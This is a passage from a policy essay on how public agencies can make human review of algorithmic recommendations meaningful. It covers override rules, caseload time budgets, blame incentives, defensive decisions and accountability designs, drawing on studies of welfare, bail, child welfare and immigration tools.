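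All this is consistent with what Privacy International says about explanations, because staff may hear that they are free to reject a recommendation and still find that rejecting it takes longer. The Home Office's account also makes the unequal time limits harder to understand. Locking an acceptance quickly would make obvious sense if it started an enforcement action. Since it doesn't, officials could reasonably have as long to change an acceptance as they have to change a rejection.

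If only officials who override the tool must give reasons, overriding takes more work than agreeing. There is also no record of why an official agreed, so if she accepts a wrong output, nobody can tell afterwards whether she considered the case. The rule does have advantages: it takes little time overall, it makes officials think before they depart from a tool that is usually right, and the supplier can learn from their reasons what the tool gets wrong.

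Asking for reasons both ways removes the imbalance but takes a great deal of time. Suppose an official handles 60 cases a day, rejects six, and needs three minutes to write a reason:

| Rule | Reasons written per day | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 6 | 18 |
| Rejections and one acceptance in ten | about 11 | about 34 |
| Every decision | 60 | 180 |

The last rule would take 40 per cent of a 450-minute day, and officials would soon be pasting the same sentence into every file. The middle rule would take about a quarter of an hour more than the first. The software should pick the acceptances at random and ask for the reason only after the official has confirmed, so that she can't tell in advance which cases will need one. She should have to name at least one fact in the file that supports the decision, so "I agree with the tool" would not be enough. Rejecting will still take longer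 than accepting in most cases, but an official who accepts everything without reading will soon have trouble finding facts to name.

It also matters who reads the reasons for an override. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a program that Dutch municipal caseworkers use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written law as a set of coded rules, and the caseworker makes the final decision. Quality assurance staff check whether deviations from Avola's recommendation are justified.

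In the study by De Troya and colleagues, one participant from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and reluctant to write a justification that quality staff would examine. The researchers included this in a scenario of how a wrongful refusal could happen. The suggestion is plausible but remains conjecture, because the study did not measure any pressure on caseworkers. None of its eight participants was a caseworker; they came from algorithm governance, product management, ombudsman offices and civil society.

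However caseworkers feel about this arrangement, quality staff who examine only deviations can find harmful overrides but not wrong outputs that caseworkers accepted. An agency could give these staff equal numbers of acceptances and deviations, hide the algorithm's recommendation, and ask whether each decision was right. They would then have no reason to treat disagreement with the algorithm as something that needs justifying.

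### What the software lets an official decide

Sometimes the software gives officials no way to enter the decision or the reasoning they have in mind. Disability examiners in the United States must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first assess a claim. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion article by a data scientist and army reserve officer, describes how eCAT takes examiners through the five steps that the regulations prescribe. The examiner answers questions on a series of screens, and eCAT turns the answers into a standard explanation of the decision. So its designers have fixed the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each stage.

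In version 9.0 of eCAT, the Social Security Administration stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, but it did not change the regulation itself. Talbert worries about appeals, where judges see the explanation that eCAT produced. If the screens leave out a lawful line of reasoning, the judges cannot know that the software, not the examiner, excluded it.

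Fixed screens also stop examiners from skipping a step and make decisions easier to compare. If examiners were using Rule 204.00 by mistake, blocking it may have spared some claimants a wrong decision. Talbert gives no figures on how many decisions changed.

In Talbert's other, clearer example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make about people in detention. An officer who thought release was right then always had to disagree with the tool. Talbert cites an estimate that the change halved the number of releases.

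Privacy International describes a similar limit in a second Home Office tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a device that is not fitted to the body. According to Privacy International, reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation. A reviewer who thinks neither device is justified may have no way to record that view.

Officials who can't choose the result they want may change the data instead. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at an agency in Wisconsin, where caseworkers scored foster children on a 104-item assessment called CANS. CANS was designed to help people talk about a child's needs, but the state also used the scores to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to set payments to foster parents. Four in five participants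 said they had to use the placement that CANS recommended.

Staff sometimes could not follow the recommendation. When CANS recommended a residential centre with no vacancies, they altered the scores until it recommended a setting that had room. One child became severely ill around the holidays each year, and a foster parent had to stop work to care for the child. CANS scores covered only the past 30 days, so staff edited them in advance to account for the illness. They also raised scores to keep foster parents from giving up a child for financial reasons. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labour of making a badly fitting system produce a usable result.

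Repair work solves the caseworker's immediate problem but makes other problems worse. The same scores also determined services, so some children went to therapy they did not need, and the agency could no longer trust its data on children's mental health. If caseworkers had been able to record "no vacancy" and choose another placement, they could have left the true scores in the file.

Every review screen therefore needs an "other" option that takes effect and has room for an explanation. Officials may overuse it, and free text is hard to count, but someone who reads those entries once a month will learn which options the designers left out. The agency should also treat removing an option as a change of policy that needs a named official's approval. Talbert goes further and wants the agency to assess whether existing law requires public notice and comment when a change substantially alters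 the lines of reasoning available or significantly affects outcomes.

### Recording a view before seeing the output

Green suggests that officials decide provisionally before they see the algorithm's output. Besides helping accuracy, this leaves a record of when they change their decisions. If the adviser records "high support", sees "low support" on the next screen and confirms the lower rating, anyone checking the log can tell that she changed her mind or gave way. An ordinary log would not include her first decision.

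The main drawback is that an official who has to form her own view of every case before seeing the tool's output saves no time by using it. An agency that bought the tool to work faster will probably want this only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and for a sample of the rest. With some tools, forming a view first is almost impossible. IPIC brings a case to an official's attention because it recommends an action, so she knows roughly what the output is before she opens the file.

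Officials may also treat the first view as a formality. If nearly everyone enters the most common category within seconds and then adopts the output, the exercise has failed, and the agency can see this in the timestamps. An adviser who has put her view in writing may also defend it against a better prediction, which is harder to detect. The field studies of judges, caseworkers and call screeners did not test whether this happens, so an agency trying the method should count harmful overrides as well as corrective ones.

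### What happens while a disagreement is open

When an override needs consent or a second opinion, many procedures don't specify what happens to the citizen in the meantime. The existing situation or the algorithm's output then usually continues. For example, someone with an ankle tag keeps wearing it while two officials disagree about whether it is necessary.

An agency does better to choose the interim result that would be easier to undo if it proved wrong. For the jobseeker with the back injury, the office could reserve a training place for ten days. If the manager then rejects the override, the place has stood empty only briefly, whereas if the office lets the placement stand and the course starts without her, she may wait months for the next one. When a benefit payment is in dispute, paying in full and recovering the money later can leave a poor household with a debt, so a partial payment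 may be safer. When a child may be in danger, the interim step might be a visit the same day.

Any protective rule lets people raise a disagreement to get the interim result they want. An adviser could dispute placements just to hold training places for her clients. Short deadlines limit this, as does counting the disputes each official loses.

A citizen may also disagree with the algorithm's recommendation. De Troya and colleagues report that staff in the Avola municipality sort complaints by department and then pass them to the caseworker responsible for the case. She knows the file best, but she would have to find fault with her own decision to accept the recommendation. She could supply the facts and a different official could decide.

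### Who may suspend the system

Somebody needs the power to stop the whole system, because a reviewer can reject individual outputs without changing what happens in other offices. In Allegheny County, screeners compensated for a fault in the tool for about two and a half years without knowing the fault existed. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a short opinion piece about US federal agencies, argues that agencies should give designated officials this power before a system goes into use. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to suspend high-risk systems in some circumstances, but lets them decide which official does it.

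The system owner, the senior official who answers for the algorithm's adoption, performance and continued use, has the authority to stop it but may have argued for buying it. So a second official with no stake in the purchase, such as the head of the specialist review unit, should be able to suspend it for a few days without asking the owner. Office managers could be allowed to stop using its output locally for a day. Some of these stops will be false alarms, which the agency has to accept if it wants to stop the algorithm early when something is wrong.

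Whoever holds the power needs enough information to judge when to use it. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, the Home Office told the person who had requested the IPIC documents that it checked the tool's data and rules once a year using random samples. A fault that arose just after one check could last almost a year before the next. The Avola municipality's fundamental rights assessment noted that nobody tracked error rates at all, because errors were supposedly too marginal to express as a number. An official there who wanted to suspend Avola because of rising errors would have had no figures to support the decision.

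Overrides can signal a problem much sooner. The agency could require the specialist unit to examine the tool within two days whenever officials give the same reason for five overrides in one week. The right threshold depends on the volume of cases. If it is too low, the unit will spend time every week investigating coincidences and will soon ask to raise it.

### The time budget

Suppose an official must handle 60 cases in a 450-minute working day, which leaves seven and a half minutes for each. If opening the file, comparing it with the algorithm's inputs and sometimes telephoning the citizen takes 20 minutes, she can properly check only 22 cases a day. Checking all 60 would take 1,200 minutes, or a full day's work for about 2.7 people.

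Even that assumes officials spend the whole day checking cases. If meetings, training and email take a fifth of the day, 360 minutes remain, so one official can check 18 cases and all 60 require 3.3 officials. An agency should test the 20-minute estimate before relying on it, for example by timing ten experienced officials on a normal mix of cases, including the difficult ones that take an hour. The supplier's demonstration is a poor guide because it usually uses complete data and leaves out the time spent trying to reach citizens by phone.

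The agency should also count the time officials spend entering data into the tool. Saxena and Guha point out that discussions of algorithms in public services tend to leave out this "data labour". Completing the 104 items of CANS at 15 seconds each would take 26 minutes, before anyone had considered the result. Caseworkers in that agency also spent time altering scores that produced an unworkable placement.

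Staff at the same agency liked a second tool, 7ei, much better, probably partly because the agency set aside working hours for them to think about its scores, which it had not done for CANS. 7ei tracked seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and the capacity of the caregivers, rather than predicting a single outcome. Frontline staff scored and discussed cases in special meetings with experienced colleagues. Only one member of each team learned the scoring rules, so that the others could concentrate on the case. The agency also paid for continuing training and specialist supervision. Participants said the tool led to better outcomes for some families, though Saxena and Guha did not compare those families with others. The tool's design may have mattered as much as the meetings.

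If an agency can't pay for 2.7 people, it has to choose which cases get a full check. One official can give 20 cases the full 20 minutes and confirm the other 40 in a minute each. If the workload forces her to, she will do this anyway, and will probably pick the cases by instinct. The agency can instead set a rule, such as fully checking every case with missing or outdated data. In the earlier example, these were a fifth of the cases and contained most of the errors. Checking 12 such cases out of 60 would take 240 minutes, leaving a little over four minutes for each of the others.

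In four minutes, a reviewer can notice that a file belongs to the wrong person but can hardly question a forecast. The agency should say openly that the algorithm in effect decides those 48 cases, and apply whatever safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

### Targets and savings already booked

A throughput target can act as a cap on overrides even if nobody intended one. Suppose that accepting an output takes seven minutes and rejecting it takes twelve, because the official has to read more and write a reason. If she must close 60 cases in 450 minutes, she has time to reject only six. Much like the caseworker in *Budgeting Discretion*, she then saves her overrides for the worst cases and lets smaller errors through.

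The Home Office said it had no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's recommendations, while Privacy International said punishing casework targets and backlogs gave officials a reason to accept them. Both could be right, because a target for closed cases favours whichever answer is quicker. Privacy International offered no measurements of how much this affected officials. Robodebt's volume targets worked in a similar way.

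The agency could count a rejection as 1.7 cases, to match the time it takes. That would remove the penalty, but if the weight were even slightly too generous, officials who were behind could catch up by rejecting correct outputs. A simpler remedy is to drop daily targets for individuals and track the whole office's backlog, though citizens may then wait longer. For someone with no income, a correct decision in six weeks can be worse than a slightly wrong one tomorrow, so the agency has to limit waiting times and staff the office to meet that limit.

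The staffing often depends on promises that the agency made when it bought the tool. Suppose three officials used to decide the 60 cases a day, at about 20 minutes each. In its business case, the agency assumes that one person can confirm all the tool's outputs, and the finance department takes two salaries out of next year's budget. If every case still needs a 20-minute check, the agency can save only a third of a post. By cutting two, it has decided that 38 people a day will not get that check, whatever training or override procedure it provides.

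An agency can avoid the problem by measuring how long review takes in a trial before it promises any savings, and by including the reviewers' hours in the cost of the tool. Some tools will then look too expensive, but others will still be worth buying because they find cases that officials would have missed, or because the office needs to review only a fifth of the outputs.

Cutting the posts also makes it harder to suspend the tool. With one official left, the office can decide 22 cases a day without the tool while 60 arrive, so a five-day suspension leaves 190 people waiting. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the tool, even with good evidence that something is wrong. The agency needs staff it can borrow from elsewhere, or a simple rule for deciding urgent cases by hand, and it should test the arrangement for a day while the tool is working normally.

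## Changing what an official risks by disagreeing with the algorithm

An adviser can have the skill, permission and time to override a placement and still confirm one she thinks is wrong. She may expect more trouble from an override that turns out badly than from a wrong output she accepted. She is then worried about blame, the penalty a person suffers when a decision seems to have gone wrong, whether or not they were at fault. This penalty can be a disciplinary letter, a poor appraisal or a manager's remark in front of colleagues.

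### A small model of the choice

Suppose the official cares only about protecting herself. Let p be the chance, in her view, that the output is wrong. F is the blame she expects if she follows a wrong output, D is the blame she expects if she overrides a right one, and c is the effort of overriding, in the same units. Following the output costs her pF on average, and overriding it costs (1 − p)D + c. She therefore overrides when

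pF > (1 − p)D + c

which is the same as p > (D + c) ÷ (F + D). The right-hand side is how sure she has to be that the output is wrong before she will change it.

| Situation | F | D | c | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken overrides bring nine times the blame | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| Equal blame | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, but overriding takes effort | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
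| Following a wrong output brings nine times the blame | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Hardly anyone checks accepted outputs, and overriding takes effort | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | No certainty is enough |

The first row can arise even without a harsh manager, because F and D are expected blame and so depend on how often mistakes are noticed as well as how they are punished. Suppose any mistake that comes to light brings the adviser 10 units of blame. If her manager reads nearly every override, nine in ten mistaken overrides may come to light, which makes D equal to 9. If nobody looks at accepted outputs unless the jobseeker complains, perhaps one wrong output in ten comes to light, which makes F equal to 1. The adviser then has to be 90 per cent sure that an output is wrong before she overrides it, even though her manager treats both mistakes alike.

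In the last row, the effort of overriding is greater than the blame for following a wrong output. If the agency promised never to criticise a mistaken override, D would fall to zero, but the adviser would still gain nothing by overriding, even if she were certain the output was wrong. To change this, the agency would have to make overriding easier or start examining the outputs that officials accept.

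Most officials also care what happens to the citizen, which makes these results less extreme. Suppose the adviser minds either kind of wrong decision by 5 units, whether or not anyone blames her. In the first row, she then compares 1 + 5 with 9 + 5, and the threshold falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Her concern for the citizen moves her closer to the right decision, but the blame still keeps her from overriding a placement she thinks is probably wrong.

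### Where the threshold should be

The agency should want an official to override an output when leaving it is expected to harm citizens more than changing it. If a wrong placement and a mistaken override do equal harm, the official should override when she is more than 50 per cent sure that the placement is wrong. Suppose the adviser is 80 per cent sure that each of 50 placements a year is wrong, and 40 of them are. If she overrides only when she is at least 90 per cent sure, she changes none of them, which protects the ten right placements but leaves the 40 wrong ones in place.

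Fear of blame can also make officials override the algorithm too often. Suppose a call screener follows a low risk score and closes a report, the child later dies, and a newspaper prints the screener's name. Her colleagues may then expect nine times as much blame for following a low score that proves wrong as for ordering a needless investigation. They will override any low score that they think has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If they receive 100 reports with low scores, each with a 12 per cent chance of being wrong, they will investigate all 100 families, about 88 of them needlessly.

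Whether that is too many depends on how the agency weighs the harms. If it considers a missed child ten times as bad as a needless visit, as in the earlier example, the threshold should be 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, and the frightened screeners are using almost exactly the right one. If it considers a missed child three times as bad, the threshold should be 25 per cent, and they are investigating far too often. The agency should try to make the blame for each mistake roughly proportional to the harm it does.

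All of this assumes that the official estimates p accurately, but most of the bail judges described earlier chose their overrides no better than chance. An agency should therefore change the incentives only for reviewers who have shown in a test or trial that they can tell wrong outputs from right ones.

### Defensive decisions in a public administration

A defensive decision protects the decision-maker even though another option would serve the citizen or the agency better. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The managers reported an average of 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

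The true figure may be higher. Senior managers had to forward the invitation to the level below, and those who expected embarrassing answers may not have done so. People also tend to under-report behaviour of this kind, even anonymously. The survey covered managers, not caseworkers, and did not ask about algorithms, but it is still relevant because managers like these decide whether to approve an override and how to treat an adviser whose override goes wrong.

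The managers' examples suggest that they feared the people around them more than the courts. Few mentioned legal consequences. Avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates accounted for 35 per cent of the examples, and giving in to pressure from superiors for 19 per cent. One manager hired a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted him to. But when Artinger and colleagues asked what would reduce defensive decisions, 49 per cent of the answers called for more information or resources, which would have done little to prevent most of the decisions in the examples. An agency that asks its officials why they don't override an algorithm should probably give more weight to the cases they describe than to the remedies they propose.

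Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to an error by looking for its cause instead of a culprit. The correlation was moderate, at 0.31, and a single survey cannot show causation. A later experiment provides some causal support. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers scenarios to decide on. Defensive decisions increased only when people did not feel safe speaking up and their leader also did not come across as authentic.

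A defensive decision can be a risky one. Artinger and colleagues give the example of an investor who buys an asset he thinks is overvalued because everyone else is buying it. Similarly, an adviser who confirms a placement she doubts is risking the jobseeker's income to reduce the risk to herself. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis include inaction as defensive behaviour, because officials may do nothing for fear of personal loss. Accepting an output is often the closest option to inaction that the software offers.

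### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

The best field evidence that a recommendation can affect decisions without adding information comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge decided within minutes whether to require money bail. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk, but the checklist did not change.

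*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare defendants covered by the new recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase may have come from the risk rating itself, because the law also required judges to consider the rating, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, she attributed a 30 to 40 per cent increase to the recommendation alone, for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

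As a second check, she looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from a low rating for these people, yet the share of decisions that did not require money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright explains this with a model in which judges worry about their reputation. Since the public can see a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention, a judge risks blame mainly for releasing people. A recommendation to release lets her share that blame with the legislature. Suppose, for illustration, that detaining someone does the judge 1 unit of harm and a crime by someone she released does her 10. She will release only people whose risk is below 10 per cent. If the recommendation reduces the harm from such a crime to 6, she will release people with a risk of up to about 17 per cent, although her opinion of each defendant has not changed.

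The results fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may have seen the recommendation as the legislature's view of what bail was for, and followed it out of respect for the law. Overriding it also took a little effort because they had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's study separates recommendations from predictions. The evidence from US immigration detention cannot, because, as she points out, the agency changed its tool's predictions at the same time as it removed the option to recommend release.

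Fear of blame explains only part of what judges do. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain takes the greatest personal risk, yet the judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of those recommendations. Either they cared about other things, such as the harm jail does to the defendant, or the tool recommended detention too often. The behaviour that Angelova and colleagues found before elections fits the blame model better, because voters could soon punish a judge for a release that went wrong.

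The Kentucky result gives agencies a reason to be careful with recommendations. An official who sees only a score of 14 has to decide what to do, but the words "recommended: low support" also give her an excuse, which makes her more likely to follow the tool whether it is right or wrong. An agency that wants an independent check could show the reviewer the score and the data behind it without a recommended action.

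### Whether the public blames officials less for following an algorithm

An algorithm does not shield judges from public blame, though they may expect it to. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this in survey experiments on three representative American samples. All participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised probation or prison, so the judge had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

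In the first study, which pooled two samples totalling 2,765 people, participants blamed the judge slightly more when he had received advice from an algorithm than when he had decided alone. The difference was 9 per cent of the scale if he followed the advice and about 6 per cent if he went against it, but these two figures did not differ significantly. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In a second study of 1,423 people, neither following the algorithm nor going against it changed blame significantly compared with deciding alone.

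Participants in the first study blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they did not blame the judge any less. One possible reason, from the second study, is that some people thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on his own judgement. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, people who trusted experts most blamed him about a third more than people who trusted them least.

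*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a Dutch experiment with 2,483 participants, reached a similar result for organisations. It found that citizens held public bodies as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They held an organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had.

Ozer and colleagues tested only one crime, in which the victim died, and the judge's error was always a release. People reading a short scenario may also react differently from people following a real scandal in the news. Still, if the public blames both mistakes about equally, F and D are close in terms of public blame, and the official's threshold should be near 50 per cent.

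This suggests that where officials expect far more blame for overriding the algorithm than for following it, much of the difference comes from inside the agency. Few citizens will hear of a jobseeker's placement, but the adviser's manager can read the override log every month. The pressure Allegheny's staff described also came from colleagues. The agency can't control press coverage, but it can decide which mistakes its managers look for and how they respond.

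### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on an official who followed a wrong output that she had no real chance of catching. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and ran it.

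One of Elish's main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

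Elish objects to the way newspapers and officials singled out the operators' action, though she does not deny that it made the accident much worse. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the blocked part was causing trouble but chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and the designers had built a control room that gave the people in it wrong information. A presidential commission described these wider problems but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures.

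Elish's cases show how blame can fall on operators, but not how often it does, because she chose well-known accidents that illustrate the idea. The survey results offer some support for her idea, since people who blamed the algorithm did not blame the judge any less. The Detroit police chief who blamed his investigators did something similar to what Elish describes.

An official in a crumple zone has a high F, which in the model makes her override more. But more blame for accepting wrong outputs reduces automation bias only if she can tell which outputs are wrong. If she has four minutes per case and can't see the inputs, p is about the same for every case, so more blame will not help her find the errors. She will either keep accepting nearly everything and feel worse about it, or override cases that merely look unusual. Blaming her helps the agency only when she had the time and information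 to catch the error.

### When accountability makes people check

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It need not involve blame, and in some experiments it has reduced automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins's thesis on accountability between people and automation cites this experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. An office that holds its advisers accountable mainly for the number of cases they close should not expect the same benefit.

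Telling people that they are accountable doesn't always improve their performance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a simulated cockpit where some of the automation failed. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also found benefits among people who felt accountable. These findings are weaker evidence than a successful intervention would be, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

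The psychologist Philip Tetlock, interviewed by Beck (2017), said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In his view, accountability helps if people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and if they respect the audience but don't know what it wants to hear. They must also be under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Otherwise they may adopt the audience's opinion.

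Many agencies meet none of these conditions. An adviser whose manager has complained about the override rate knows what the manager wants to hear. If she has to explain herself only after an override has gone wrong, she will defend her decision instead of reconsidering it. It would be better to tell her in advance that an experienced colleague from another office, who has no reason to prefer a high or a low override rate, will ask about a few of her decisions each month, whether or not she followed the tool.

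### Process, outcomes or both

An agency can hold officials accountable for how they decide (process accountability) or for what happens afterwards (outcome accountability). Outcomes depend partly on luck, although they may look like the fairer test because citizens have to live with them. If an adviser makes 50 overrides a year, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, about ten will be wrong. Under outcome accountability, her manager could criticise her for each of those ten, even though she was doing what the agency wants.

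Laboratory studies have tended to favour process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and give up failing projects sooner. They doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. The experimenters usually did not define a good process, so participants had to think of one they could defend to anybody. Office staff normally know which procedure their managers approve of, and following it can become a ritual that excuses poor results. Participants under process accountability also often expected a respectful interview, while others got only a bonus for correct answers, so some of the benefit may have come from better treatment.

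*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one fact depends on another. Officials often face tasks of the second kind. A back injury matters much more to a warehouse worker than to a bookkeeper, but an official who works through a checklist one item at a time may give it the same weight for both.

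*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) compared the errors that process and outcome accountability encourage when people learn to make predictions from several imperfect clues. Process accountability made participants stick too closely to the prescribed rule, and outcome accountability made them depart from it too often. In two further studies, group norms that focused on the self reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and norms that focused on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability.

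The effect of holding officials to a process depends on which process the agency prescribes. If officials must follow the algorithm unless there is an exceptional reason not to, holding them to that rule will increase automation bias, or at least lead them to accept more outputs they doubt. If they must compare the output with the file and with what the citizen says, an official who follows the process closely is doing her job. The agency should also expect some officials to check only superficially, so it should read a sample of their reasons instead of counting them.

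The largest experiment favours accountability for outcomes over accountability for process, at least in the long run. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different accountability systems in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than unaccountable ones. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters under process accountability shared more useful knowledge with others. Combining the two led to more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

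The forecasters had advantages that few officials have. Every question had a definite answer that they eventually learned, and a wrong forecast harmed nobody and could not end a career. An adviser may never find out whether the jobseeker would have found work without the training place. If she is held accountable for outcomes but hears only about the overrides that ended in complaints, she will learn to avoid complaints.

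Most agencies are best served by judging a single decision on the process the official followed and a large number of decisions on their outcomes. Over 50 overrides, an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time should get about 40 right, and luck alone will rarely take her below 34. If only 25 turn out to be right, her judgement is probably worse than she thinks, although none of the 25 failures would justify that conclusion on its own. The agency should then review the cases with her, retrain her or move her to other work.

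### A rule for judging one decision

When judging an individual official's decision, a manager should ask whether her check was sound, given what she could have known at the time. That includes the facts in the file, what the citizen told her and what she learned about the tool in training. It excludes anything that came out later, that the software hid from her or that she had no time to find. The manager should ask the same question whether the official followed the output or overrode it, because otherwise one of the two becomes the safe choice.

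| | The decision turned out right | The decision turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound check** | No action | No blame for the official, and a search for the cause in the tool, the data or the procedure |
| **Poor check** | The same response as if it had turned out wrong | Feedback or retraining, and stronger measures if it keeps happening |

Managers will probably find the lower left cell the hardest. An adviser who confirms a placement without opening the file is usually lucky, because the tool is usually right. If her manager reacts only when the tool is wrong, she will learn to worry about bad luck rather than about checking files.

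Suppose the adviser overrides the low-support placement for the woman with the back injury and gives her a training place, but the woman drops out after three weeks and the place is wasted. The adviser had written that the injury ruled out warehouse work, confirmed it with a doctor's letter and asked whether the woman could attend the course, so her check was sound and she deserves no blame. If the adviser had written only "seems motivated" and had not opened the file, her check would have been poor even if the woman had finished the course and found a job.

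An assessor who already knows how the case ended will find it hard to judge the check fairly, because warning signs look obvious afterwards. The agency can remove the outcome from the file and give the assessor the case along with three or four similar ones that ended well. If the assessor can't pick out the decision that went wrong, the manager has little reason to treat it differently from the others. This takes perhaps an hour or two of the assessor's time, so it is practical for serious cases but not for every complaint.

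The wording of the inquiry may also matter. In their 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues note that asking an official to "justify" a decision sends a different message than asking for help understanding it. They add that researchers have not yet fully examined how much such signals affect decisions. Changing a sentence on a form is easy enough that an agency need not wait for that research.

### Whether protection makes officials careless

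People who can't get into trouble for bad results may stop trying to avoid them. Forecasters in the tournament who answered to nobody did worse than the others, and the model implies a similar problem. If the agency removed all blame, both F and D would be zero, but overriding would still take effort, so an official who cared only about self-protection would always accept the algorithm's output.

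Under the rule, an official can still be blamed for a poor check. Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes longer than a glance, and an assessor examines one decision in 20. An official who skips the check 20 times saves five hours and gets caught about once. She gains by skipping unless being caught would be worse for her than five hours of extra work. A day of retraining might be enough to deter her, or a month of having a colleague countersign her decisions. Frequent inspection therefore lets an agency keep its penalties mild. If the assessor examined only one decision in 200, the consequence would have to be ten times as unpleasant.

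Once she has made a sound check, her risk of blame is the same whether she follows the output or overrides it, so her choice depends only on the effort of overriding and her concern for the citizen. If she gives either kind of wrong decision a weight of 5 units and the effort of overriding a weight of 0.5, she will override when she is more than 55 per cent sure that the output is wrong. That threshold is close to the 50 per cent the agency wanted, and much better than the adviser's initial 90 per cent.

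Punishing bad outcomes doesn't reliably make people careful either. The weaker bail judges responded to another defendant's violent crime by detaining more low-risk people. An official who fears a bad outcome can protect herself by checking more thoroughly or by always choosing the answer that nobody will question, which takes less time.

Some carelessness will still get through, because an official can learn to write reasons that sound good and an assessor who is a friendly colleague may be too generous. Protection should not cover someone who knowingly ignores the file, invents a reason or decides out of prejudice, but managers will sometimes disagree about what counts as honest error. None of the experiments tested this rule on officials who review an algorithm, so an agency that adopts it should start with one or two offices and see whether the quality of the checks falls.

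Officials will also wait to see what happens to the first colleague whose override goes badly wrong. A written promise of protection will do little to reassure them if that colleague's next appraisal mentions the case. The agency cannot promise to protect officials from courts, journalists or politicians, but it can promise not to discipline them, mark them down or disclose their names if they checked the case properly. It still owes the citizen a correction and an explanation, which someone other than the official who made the override has to provide.

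## Assigning accountability across the agency

If an agency promises not to punish an official who checked a case properly, someone else has to answer for the decision if it was wrong. Usually several people could have prevented the error, because they bought the tool, supplied its data, set its cut-offs or decided how long a check may take.

### Responsibility and the power to decide

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, propose a limit on what an organisation may ask of any one person: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." They argue that when an organisation introduces an algorithm, power often moves from its staff to outside developers, while the staff stay responsible for the decisions. If an employer tells staff to use an algorithm that discriminates and gives them no means of understanding or questioning it, Adensamer and colleagues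 think the employer cannot hold the staff accountable for the discrimination.

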